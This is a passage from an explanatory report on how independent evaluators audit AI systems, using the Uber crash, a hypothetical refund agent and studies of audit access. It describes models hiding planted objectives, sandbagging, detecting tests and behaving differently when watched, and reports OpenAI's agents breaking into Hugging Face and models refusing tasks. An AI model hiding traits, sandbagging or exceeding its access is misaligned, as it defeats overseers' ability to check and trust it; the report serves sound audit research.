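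The operator worked for Uber, which had weakened its own safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars but put the volume of testing ahead of caution. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

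The worst weakness was in how the braking software and the operator worked together. The one-second delay relied on her watching the road, yet the software did not alert her when the delay began. Her inattention would have mattered less in a car that braked automatically.

An evaluator who tested only the perception model would have noticed the unstable labels, but might still have been reassured because the sensors detected the woman at about 350 feet in the dark and the software tracked her until the impact. That test would not have covered the reset of her path, the delay, the braking limits, the disabled factory system, the operator or the staffing decision.

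Changes to other parts of the system could have changed the outcome even if Uber's perception model had been no better. Volvo simulated the crash with its factory braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed at which the pedestrian function was meant to work. But when the British research centre Thatcham staged a similar crossing with a dummy, the factory system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car substantially. The NTSB also estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

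Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly and braked in time. By then Uber had also changed its path prediction and emergency braking, so the result cannot show how much the better classification contributed.

### Agents built on language models

The parts of a software agent are easier to rearrange than those of a car. A shop can turn one refund agent into a rather different one in an afternoon by changing any of these:

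- The instructions. A request to keep complaints low may lead the model to pay whoever complains loudest.
- The tools. An agent that can search all order records can find another customer's address, while one whose tool returns only the sender's orders cannot.
- The permissions. A spending cap limits how much a wrong decision can cost before a clerk has to approve it.
- The monitoring. A check on daily totals will catch overspending but not unequal treatment.
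- Other agents. One of them may decide which emails the refund agent receives, and in what order.

Suppose the shop receives 100 valid claims for $50 each in a day, 30 from customers who make threats and 70 from customers who are polite. The language model judges each claim on the receipt alone and approves every one it reads. The daily refund budget is $2,000, enough for 40 payments. In one configuration, the agent handles emails in the order they arrive, with threatening and polite ones evenly mixed. It pays 12 of the customers who made threats and 28 of the polite ones, which is 40 per cent of each group, so the shop meets the norm that threats should bring no advantage.

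In another configuration, the shop adds a second agent that moves emails likely to lead to a public complaint to the front of the queue. All 30 customers who made threats now get their money that day, but only 10 of the 70 polite ones (14 per cent) do. The language model has not changed, and it would pass any test that compared its decisions on polite and threatening emails. The two groups would fare equally if the shop removed either the sorting or the budget, since everyone gets paid when there is no budget. This example is invented, so it shows only that such a result is possible. An evaluator has to run the agent as the shop has set it up to find out whether it actually happens.

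Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want outside evaluators to work this way. The organisations in their title would be licensed bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. They cite Kroll and colleagues (2026), who argue that nobody can infer safety from a model's performance alone, and that emerging evaluation standards mostly address model behaviour and neglect the systems around the models. If Kroll and colleagues are right about the standards, an agent could meet most of them and still treat customers as the second configuration does.

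### The evaluation boundary

If a finding applies to a particular arrangement of parts, the evaluator has to state which one. The evaluation boundary is the stated version, parts, uses and conditions to which a finding applies. Kalkar and colleagues list what the record of a finding should include. The entries below for the refund agent are invented.

| What the finding names | Refund agent |
|---|---|
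| The system, its version, components and connections | The language model, instructions, sorting agent and payment server installed on 1 October |
| Purpose, permitted and excluded uses, and setting | Refunds for goods bought online; no injury claims |
| Users, people affected, and which decisions humans make | Customers and shop staff; a clerk decides claims above $100 |
| Data, outputs and tools that influence the result | Customer mailbox, order records, refund tool |
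| Controls and constraints | Daily budget; weekly comparison of payments to polite and threatening customers |
| What the evaluator left out, and how this limits the finding | Emails in languages other than English; no conclusion about those customers |

The Tempe investigators took similar care. They recorded the car's software version and stated that their description applied to the system installed at the time of the crash, because Uber had since changed it. Uber allowed its test cars in the area to drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. It set no limit on lighting, so an evaluator who had observed the cars only by day would have had to exclude night driving, when the crash happened, from any conclusions.

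The boundary should also include how a system's operator enforces its conditions. Uber's software would not engage off a mapped route, but the weather limits and the phone ban depended on the people in the cars. In its 2016 draft, IEEE called it naive to expect a written disclaimer to protect users. It recommended designs that prevent people from operating a system outside safe conditions, including conditions that depend on the user's own behaviour. A car that refused to drive itself while the person in the driver's seat looked at a phone would meet this recommendation. After the crash, Uber partly met it by installing a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when that person looks away for several seconds.

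### Changes that void a finding

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator review the finding and reassess the system when a new version of the language model replaces the one assessed, or when the technology around the model changes significantly. They also propose that a finding should not transfer automatically to another setting, workflow, customer base, jurisdiction, group of users or consequential use. A shop that began using its refund agent to decide warranty claims would need a new finding even if the software had not changed.

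A software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault in August 2025, so a July approval of the cars' conduct around buses could have been out of date a month later. Changes outside the driving software matter too. Uber's move from two operators to one might not have appeared in a list of software updates, but it should have voided any finding that relied on two people watching.

When a system changes, a finding about it should lapse until someone independent of the development team has checked whether the change could affect the behaviour the finding covers. Voiding every finding after every change would be unworkable for a fleet that receives frequent updates, whereas this check might take only a few minutes for a new icon in the passenger app. The check depends on the developer keeping a record of changes, as IEEE recommended, and on somebody passing it on. The shop may not control when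 its supplier updates the model, and Kalkar and colleagues note that companies using other firms' AI rarely have access to the developer information that an evaluation needs.

Some findings go out of date even when nobody has changed anything. For example, customers may learn which phrases bring a quick refund. In a supervised car, better software can make the operator less attentive because they see fewer failures. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want verification to continue after deployment, using reports of incidents and real-world use.

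### Where a review can stop

One objection to reviewing the whole system is that the review has no natural end. The road, the street lighting and the regulator's own rules all influence what a car does. The Tempe investigation examined all of these, along with an ornamental brick path on the central reservation that looked like a place to walk, and it took 20 months. An inquiry into one death can take that long, but a regulator with several fleets waiting for permits cannot. There are also too many possible systems to examine, since an agent with ten parts and three settings for each has 59,049 configurations.

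The evaluation boundary removes most of this work, because an evaluator has to examine only the configurations that the developer proposes to run. The finding does not cover any others. Khlaaf uses the operational design domain for the same purpose, and considers the risks of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate without one.

A developer could draw the boundary of the assessed system around only the parts that work well. If Uber had submitted only its driving software for assessment, the operator would have been left out, although the software's emergency design depended on her. An evaluator can guard against this by including every part whose failure would invalidate a favourable finding. That test would have included the operator and excluded the car's entertainment system. If the evaluator cannot examine such a part, the finding should state that it depends on that part doing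 its job.

Within the boundary, the evaluator can review the riskier parts more closely. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need independent verification based on how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomous the system is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, whether it uses sensitive data, whether people can contest its decisions, and whether existing oversight is adequate. In their example, a model may need an outside evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. The evaluator can use the same criteria to choose which parts of a system to examine closely. For the refund agent, the evaluator might test the sorting and the payment limits thoroughly and only sample the wording of its replies. How closely an outsider can examine each part depends on the access the developer grants.

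Where no good performance measure exists, the NTSB wants a "holistic assessment of all relevant safety areas". Relying on one number would save a regulator effort, but the number could mislead. California, for example, requires companies to report each year how often their test cars' driving systems disengage. The NTSB cites critics who fear that a developer could improve this figure by letting the software stay in control closer to the limit of what is safe, which would move the risk to another part of the system.

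Some parts of such an assessment can take little effort. Uber already had recordings of its operators, and although supervisors seldom looked at them, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. Reviewing a sample of these recordings would have been an easy way to test the safeguard on which the braking design relied. Asking what the car did in the first second of an emergency would have been even easier.

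These checks are easier to pick after the crash than before it, and any ranking of risks could put a dangerous part near the bottom. Incident records would not have corrected the ranking here, because none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars was a collision with a pedestrian. But the operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, which the records did not show.

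## How much access an evaluator needs

How much an evaluator can establish depends on what the developer lets them see. An outsider with no right to question Uber's operators would have had to stand at the roadside for weeks to learn what the operators knew about Tempe's pedestrians, and would probably never have found out about the one-second delay in braking.

The usual names for the kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and argued early on that the weakest kind is not enough. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of the most advanced AI systems had consisted mainly of sending queries and reading the answers.

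### What each kind of access can settle

An evaluator with black-box access can give the system inputs and observe its outputs. For example, the evaluator could send the refund agent a thousand invented complaints, half of them threatening, and compare the payments. This shows how the agent treats cases like those. One wrong payment is enough to prove that a fault exists, but the test cannot prove that there are no faults, since no finite number of queries covers every possible email. Casper and colleagues add that the results depend on which queries the evaluator thought of, and that black-box access does not let evaluators test a component such as an output filter separately from the rest of the system. Asking the system for its reasons helps little, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

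Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, works regardless of how the system is built, and lets the evaluator try new cases. They also claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the developer passes on the system's real answers and the system behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

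Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as the output probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. If the refund agent gave "approved" a probability of 0.51 and "declined" almost as much, a slightly different email might have reversed the decision, and an evaluator could not tell this from the reply alone. Grey-box access can show how close a decision was, but not why the agent favored one outcome.

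White-box access is permission to inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the values it computes between input and output). Casper and colleagues also include permission to fine-tune the model (train it further). With the weights, an evaluator can calculate which change to an input would be most likely to make the model fail, whereas a black-box evaluator has to guess. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove.

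White-box access also offers some evidence that a model does not have a problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An evaluator could collect examples indefinitely without ruling out that a model panders to users' politics. But if no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be treating the two differently. The evaluator may, however, have failed to find a classifier that works. And access to the weights does not make them interpretable or show what the rest of the system does with the model's output.

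Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documents, logs and staff. An evaluator can use it to establish what the developer intended, knew and chose. The cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's cars driving past, but only the company's account of its software explained why. Documents alone cannot show what the current version does, so outside-the-box access provides a separate kind of evidence and does not rank above white-box access. For a robotaxi whose priorities are set in hand-written planning code, an evaluator would learn more from the source code than from the weights of every network in the car.

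### Three audits with varying resources

A regulator deciding what access to demand needs to know how much each level improves an audit, and whether more queries would improve it as much. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by simulation. They used a small neural network, the detector, in place of an auditor, and varied what it received from the model under audit, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They ran each combination 64 times with different random draws.

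One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no. Each took five numbers as input, one of which marked the group. The training rewarded unequal treatment in some classifiers and penalised it in others, to produce a wide spread. The quantity to estimate was the demographic parity gap:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

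The refund shop with the sorting agent paid every customer who made threats but only 14 per cent of the polite ones, so the gap was 1.00 − 0.14 = 0.86.

Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries per estimate from 4 to as many as 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for detectors with at least 10,000 parameters, and enlarging the detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This is because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an evaluator can estimate it from outputs alone and mainly needs enough of them. If an evaluator just compares approval rates, and approval is about as likely as refusal, the standard error is ten percentage points with 50 customers in each group and one percentage point with 5,000.

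The other two tasks required a verdict on each answer, and Goyal and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The detector gives each answer a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two dishonest answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The dishonest answer scores higher in three of the four possible dishonest-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

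Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. If 100 replies in 10,000 are lies, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest replies will raise 585 alarms, 495 of them false.

In the manipulation task, the developer cheats by answering the evaluator's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to be as close as possible to the real one while producing the opposite answer with similar confidence. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 more small classifiers for this task. When the detector received only the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer (a stage of intermediate calculation) nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05.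 This brought the average AUROC to roughly 0.69, though that average includes detectors that had a single query per model, which performed close to chance at every level of access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

An evaluator can't tell from a bare "yes" which question produced it, but the values computed in the layer nearest the input plausibly still carry traces of the question. A developer could try to forge these internal values as well. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test it. An evaluator who runs the model on a computer that the developer does not control avoids this particular trick and needs no detector for it.

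The lie-detection task used four published language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, for instance that Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The detector receives the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the largest detector's average AUROC over the four models.

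| What the detector receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text (black-box) | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities (grey-box) | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that more data does not, on average, make up for less access. An evaluator with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scores 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scores 0.92. The 0.90 result also uses word probabilities, and an evaluator without them, who has pure black-box access, would score 0.86.

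The average also obscures differences between the models. The hidden layer scores higher than the 3,000 transcripts on Qwen (0.98 to 0.88) and Llama (0.94 to 0.92), the two tie on Gemma at 0.93, and the transcripts score higher on Mistral (0.88 to 0.85). Without Qwen, the average slightly favours the transcripts. A regulator who based an access rule on a study of one of these models could easily get it wrong for another, as Goyal and colleagues warn.

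These scores are all for the kind of lie the detector was trained on. The researchers then tested the same detectors on unfamiliar kinds, in which the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, picked a wrong option on purpose, or claimed the opposite of its usual self-description. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong options it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. For detectors with hidden layers, extra transcripts made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse on average. Goyal and colleagues suspect that these detectors had partly learned to recognise that the model had been told to lie, a sign that is missing when a model lies for some other reason.

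The lower figure is the relevant one for a real audit, because an evaluator checking whether the refund agent deceives customers has no labelled examples of its lies to train a detector on, and would have to create some by instructing the agent to deceive. Goyal and colleagues also note that a better detector might get more out of the same access. Two of their tasks used tiny networks and synthetic data, so the finding that queries matter most for fairness and internals matter most for manipulation will probably carry over to larger systems better than the numbers will.

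### Searching for a planted objective

An evaluator of value alignment often does not know what is wrong with a system, or whether anything is, whereas a lie detector looks for a known kind of misconduct. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created this situation by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and having four human teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the objective as exploiting biases in reward models while concealing this. A reward model is a second model that grades answers during training, in place of human raters. If it grades long answers too generously, for example, the model being trained can learn to write long answers even when shorter ones would serve users better.

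Marks, Treutlein and colleagues themselves report that three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, and that the team with only API access (queries over a network connection) did not. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) emphasise the successful teams' interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activations, and mention that the unsuccessful team had no access to the training data.

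The game supports the case for deeper access, but it does not show which part of that access mattered. The winners had both the weights and the training data, so they might have succeeded with the data alone. Only one team worked under the tighter restriction, so it is unclear how much of its failure was due to the people on it.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a replica of the model for others to practise on. They built it on the open model Llama 3.3 70B and published its training data, according to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*. They did not repeat the contest between the teams.

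*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, consisting of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its planted behaviour when asked directly. The investigator is an AI agent, and Anthropic lists 13 sets of tools that the researchers gave it, some black-box and some white-box. The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. According to the paper's abstract, white-box tools could help, but the agent did best with black-box ones.

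This looks like the opposite of what Marks, Treutlein and colleagues found, but the investigators differed. An AI agent may use interpretability tools badly, and human specialists may lack the patience to write thousands of prompts. Detection also depended heavily on how the developer planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to detect than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made detection harder. An evaluator does not normally know which of these kinds of training a suspect model has had.

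More access may also achieve very little. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Jordan and Joseph summarise a contest over sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. One team prepared five models, some sandbagging and some innocent, and another team had to tell them apart. Using black-box methods and detectors that read the models' activations, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it was then allowed to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, said of the contest that further training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and that outside testers do not always have the access they need to try such training.

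### The audit gap

If hidden traits are this hard to find even with the weights, that is a problem for laws written on the assumption that somebody can rule them out. Seth and Sankarapu argue that many laws already are. For each instrument (a law, standard or official guideline), they estimate *A*, the access implied by the evidence it accepts, and *V*, the access that independent evaluators can get. They place both on a five-step scale: behavioural (their word for black-box), outside-the-box, grey-box, white-box, and state-embedded, where a government examines the system under its own authority. They call the distance from *V* up to *A* the audit gap. They grade an instrument green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if *V* falls short but better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators do not yet have at scale.

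Seth and Sankarapu assessed 21 entries, covering 17 instruments from 13 jurisdictions and four comparisons, one of them a vetoed Californian bill. They graded 16 entries amber, three red, and Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme part green and part amber. They gave no grade to a United Nations resolution. They conclude that no instrument fully matches the evidence it relies on to the access that evaluators have.

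However, the grades do not follow from the definition. Nine of the entries imply only behavioural access, which evaluators have, so all nine should be green, but Seth and Sankarapu grade eight of them amber and the ninth, Singapore's, partly amber. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, has the same access code as SB-53, California's law on frontier AI developers, but one is graded amber and the other red.

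Seth and Sankarapu's worked example for SB-53 shows how they assign grades. By their account, the law explicitly requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk and to give prompt notice of critical incidents. They reason that the risk report means little unless the developer can show, among other things, that its model has no hidden objectives. They then grade whether anyone could verify that. So the colour measures how far the accepted evidence falls short of a claim that they read into the law. That is reasonable to study, but it is not the distance between two levels of access.

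The paper also has smaller problems. Only four of its 21 entries were checked against the primary legal text. Its discussion counts four red grades, but its table has three. It credits the scale to Casper and colleagues, who did not rank outside-the-box access below grey-box access and had no state-embedded level. Its estimate of *V* reflects voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before developers began to bring in embedded evaluators. Changing five doubtful amber grades did not alter the result, but that test still assumed that every instrument implicitly demands proof that hidden traits are absent. The paper concedes that many of these laws may deliberately require a documented process instead.

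Seth and Sankarapu's central argument does not depend on the table. A model that hides a trait during testing behaves the same way as a model that never had it, so an evaluator cannot tell the two apart from their behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu limit this argument to claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective. They accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for assessing bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, and the fairness result of Goyal and colleagues is consistent with this.

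To supply the missing evidence, Seth and Sankarapu also propose requiring a detector that reads a model's activations to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on scenarios it was not trained on. The lie detectors of Goyal and colleagues would pass easily if those scenarios resembled the training ones and fail badly otherwise, so whoever chooses the scenarios would largely decide the outcome. Seth and Sankarapu do not want the developer to set the pass mark, and the developer should not choose the scenarios either.

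### Confidentiality and what its remedies cost

Developers have reasons to refuse access. Weights, code and training methods are trade secrets that a competitor could use. Logs and training data may contain personal information, such as the home addresses in the refund agent's mailbox. Anyone who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning large language models on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid their safety measures.

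The objections are serious, but they are not unique to deep access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary API access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, since AI companies recruit from one another. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for questions about performance than for questions about priorities. For example, the order in which Waymo's software ranked its duties around a school bus was part of its design, and outsiders could only infer it from the software's driving.

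Other industries manage the risk with law and contracts. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, follow common professional standards and must avoid conflicts of interest, and a regulator can penalise them for breaches. These rules place few burdens on an AI evaluator, apart from somewhat limiting what it can publish. But Casper and colleagues doubt that a company could enforce such promises on visiting auditors as firmly as on its own staff without legal backing.

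In an on-site review, evaluators work in a secure room at the developer's premises, so the weights stay in the building, and they get as much access as the parties agree on. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. On-site review takes travel and time, and it makes the evaluator dependent on the developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions to answer, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Although they were on site, they lacked even the black-box access to that model that Cen and Alur consider the minimum.

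A secure computing environment uses a technical barrier in place of the room. In the simplest version, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and runs whatever analysis the evaluator submits. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, since the evaluator can do nearly everything except copy the weights. The evaluator could write and debug the tests on a mock model first. But some results that look harmless would let a clever recipient reconstruct the weights, so the developer will want to refuse certain requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for adjudicating these disputes. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer is returning the real results, which is the same problem as in the manipulation task.

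Seth and Sankarapu propose giving evaluators access through a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can run code on secret data without revealing it. The model and its training data would stay inside, where the evaluator would rerun the developer's tests and publish the results whether or not the tests succeed. The computing budget would be capped in advance, for example at one day on a single high-end AI chip, partly to stop evaluators from searching indiscriminately for faults.

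Of these remedies, this one is the most expensive for the evaluator. Rerunning a developer's tests can expose a false report but not a fault that the developer never looked for, and a tight budget most limits audits that need many queries. The method also can't yet be applied in full to the largest models, which are likely to be the ones that most worry regulators. Seth and Sankarapu consider it feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of tests is still out of reach for models above about 405 billion.

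Under staged access, an evaluator starts with queries and sees the model's internals only if there is a reason to. This exposes few secrets when an audit goes well, but it takes the evaluator more time, because each new stage must be negotiated, and the developer learns from each request what the evaluator suspects. The greater danger is that if the evaluator may see the weights only after black-box tests have found something, a model that conceals its faults will never reach the second stage. Access is better decided by the question being examined than by the results so far. An evaluator can find out whether the refund agent pays polite and threatening customers equally by staying at the first stage and asking for more queries. If the question is whether the agent hides something from the shop, the evaluator should have the internals and the training records from the start, though they may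 still not be enough to find it.

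## Testing behaviour and proving conformity

An evaluator with enough access still has to choose a method, and the method limits what they can conclude. The table lists four ways to check, for example, whether a robotaxi follows the norm of giving way to people at crossings. They are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much of the system's possible behaviour they cover.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What a clean result supports |
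|---|---|---|
| Sampled scenarios | Runs the car through crossings drawn at random from those it will meet | An upper limit on how often it violates the norm at such crossings |
| Adversarial search | Uses each result to choose a harder crossing and tries to make the car fail | A search with these tools and this much effort found no violation |
| Exhaustive check of a bounded set | Tries every combination in a finite list of situations | No violation anywhere on the list |
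| Mathematical proof | Derives the norm from the car's decision rules | No violation in any situation the rules can represent, if the description of the system is accurate |

Testing is a weaker method than proof, but it is sometimes more useful because an evaluator can sample the behaviour of the whole car, including its cameras, while a proof usually covers one module of its software.

### What a clean run of trials supports

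Suppose the car violates the norm with some unknown probability *p* at each crossing, and the evaluator watches *n* independent trials without seeing a violation. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

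p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n trials finds no violations, the evaluator can report 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the true violation rate, because any higher rate would produce at least one violation in more than 95 per cent of such tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000 crossings. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the evaluator has no grounds for claiming so. This limit is loose for a large fleet. Waymo claims that its cars meet thousands of stopped school buses a week. If they meet 3,000, one violation in 1,000 would mean three illegal passes a week, twice the rate in Austin.

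Supporting a claim of at most one violation in a million trials takes three million trials without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, collecting them on the road would take about 19 years. If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs about 4.7 million trials in total. The software will change many times in 19 years, and any change may void the earlier trials. A simulator can run three million encounters much faster, but the bound then applies only to simulated encounters.

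Two assumptions in the derivation often fail in practice. The first is that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the car will meet. Suppose 5 per cent of real crossings happen at dusk, and the car commits a violation at one in ten of those but never in daylight. Its true rate is one violation in 200 crossings. An evaluator who runs 3,000 daylight trials will see no violations and will report an upper bound that is a fifth of the true rate.

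The other assumption is that the trials are independent. If the evaluator replays 30 recorded crossings 100 times each in a deterministic simulator, there are only 30 independent trials. The bound is then roughly one in ten, although the report could truthfully mention 3,000 clean runs. Similarly, 3,000 test emails for the refund agent are not independent if somebody wrote them from a handful of templates, and it is hard to say how many independent trials they amount to. Evaluators can limit both problems by drawing scenarios from records of real use, giving separate bounds for day and night, and reporting how many distinct situations they tried.

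### Systems that can tell a test from real use

The rule of three also holds only if the system behaves the same way in the test as outside it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can therefore make the results misleading. A model might behave better in the test because it infers that somebody is watching, or worse because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

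Current language models can distinguish evaluations from real use fairly well. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released in February 2026, and its successors may well do better. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues set out to improve, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

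These scores depend on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in the models' judgements of real-use transcripts came from which model had written the transcript. All the judging models, for instance, tended to take text by Claude models for real use. Some of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests may therefore come from recognising a writing style. The benchmark also measures how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked directly, not whether it raises the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

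The British AI Security Institute studied whether models would sabotage safety research, and looked at both their prompted and unprompted awareness of being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They found no sabotage, though two models often refused tasks. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases, or 17.1 per cent when it could reason before answering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent.

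Souly and colleagues then asked models to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones in which the institute's staff had used a coding assistant. When the simulated sessions contained ordinary coding work, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. When the simulated sessions contained the sabotage scenarios, the models could distinguish them from real ones. The researchers had made the surroundings realistic, but models may be able to recognise a test from the task itself, because few deployed models are in a position to sabotage safety research.

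This is encouraging for routine checks, because an evaluator can test how the refund agent treats polite and threatening customers with emails much like those it receives every day. Tests of rare and serious misconduct are harder to disguise, but a model's behaviour in them can still be representative if it would be equally likely to treat the task as a test in real use.

Developers often monitor how frequently a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that its language model did so at similar rates in safety evaluations and real traffic, except in tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). Comparing these rates is a sensible way to spot contrived tests, but, as the report acknowledges, a model may be aware of being tested without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that do not reason before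 answering mentioned being tested less than 1 per cent of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it.

Test recognition can make the statistical bound much looser than it appears. Suppose the refund agent recognises 80 per cent of an evaluator's 3,000 test emails and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 600 show how it treats emails it believes are real, so the bound for those is one violation in 200, five times looser than the evaluator would report. In practice, nobody knows what share of the tests an agent recognises. A model that recognises a test may not act differently, although several groups have found that altering the internal activations associated with awareness of being tested changes safety-relevant behaviour.

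Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. The paper recommends that auditors narrow a safety claim when behaviour may differ between tests and deployment. For the refund agent, a narrowed claim might be that it paid polite and threatening customers equally in 3,000 test emails, and that when asked, it could tell these emails from real ones no better than chance. This is more useful to a regulator than a bare pass, though the second part of the claim needs its own test, in which the model might also answer dishonestly.

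### Evidence from operation

Records of real use involve no contrived scenarios and no separate test for a system to recognise. They are also plentiful, because developers log their systems' behaviour and regulators require crash reports. But most of these records were collected for other purposes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) examines what goes wrong when people use them to compare systems with each other or with human drivers.

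NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The reports help the agency notice problems, but some companies can find out more about their crashes than others, early reports may contain errors, and several reports can describe the same crash. Above all, the reports do not include exposure, the number of opportunities for a crash to occur. Without it, a fleet that reports 20 crashes looks worse than one that reports 5, even if the first drove ten million miles and the second one million, which would mean rates of two and five crashes per million miles.

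The measure of exposure has to suit the norm being assessed. Miles driven are a reasonable measure for crashes but a poor one for illegally passing stopped school buses, because a company could halve its violations per mile by doubling its total mileage with midnight driving, when no school buses are running. The right denominator is the number of encounters with a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025.

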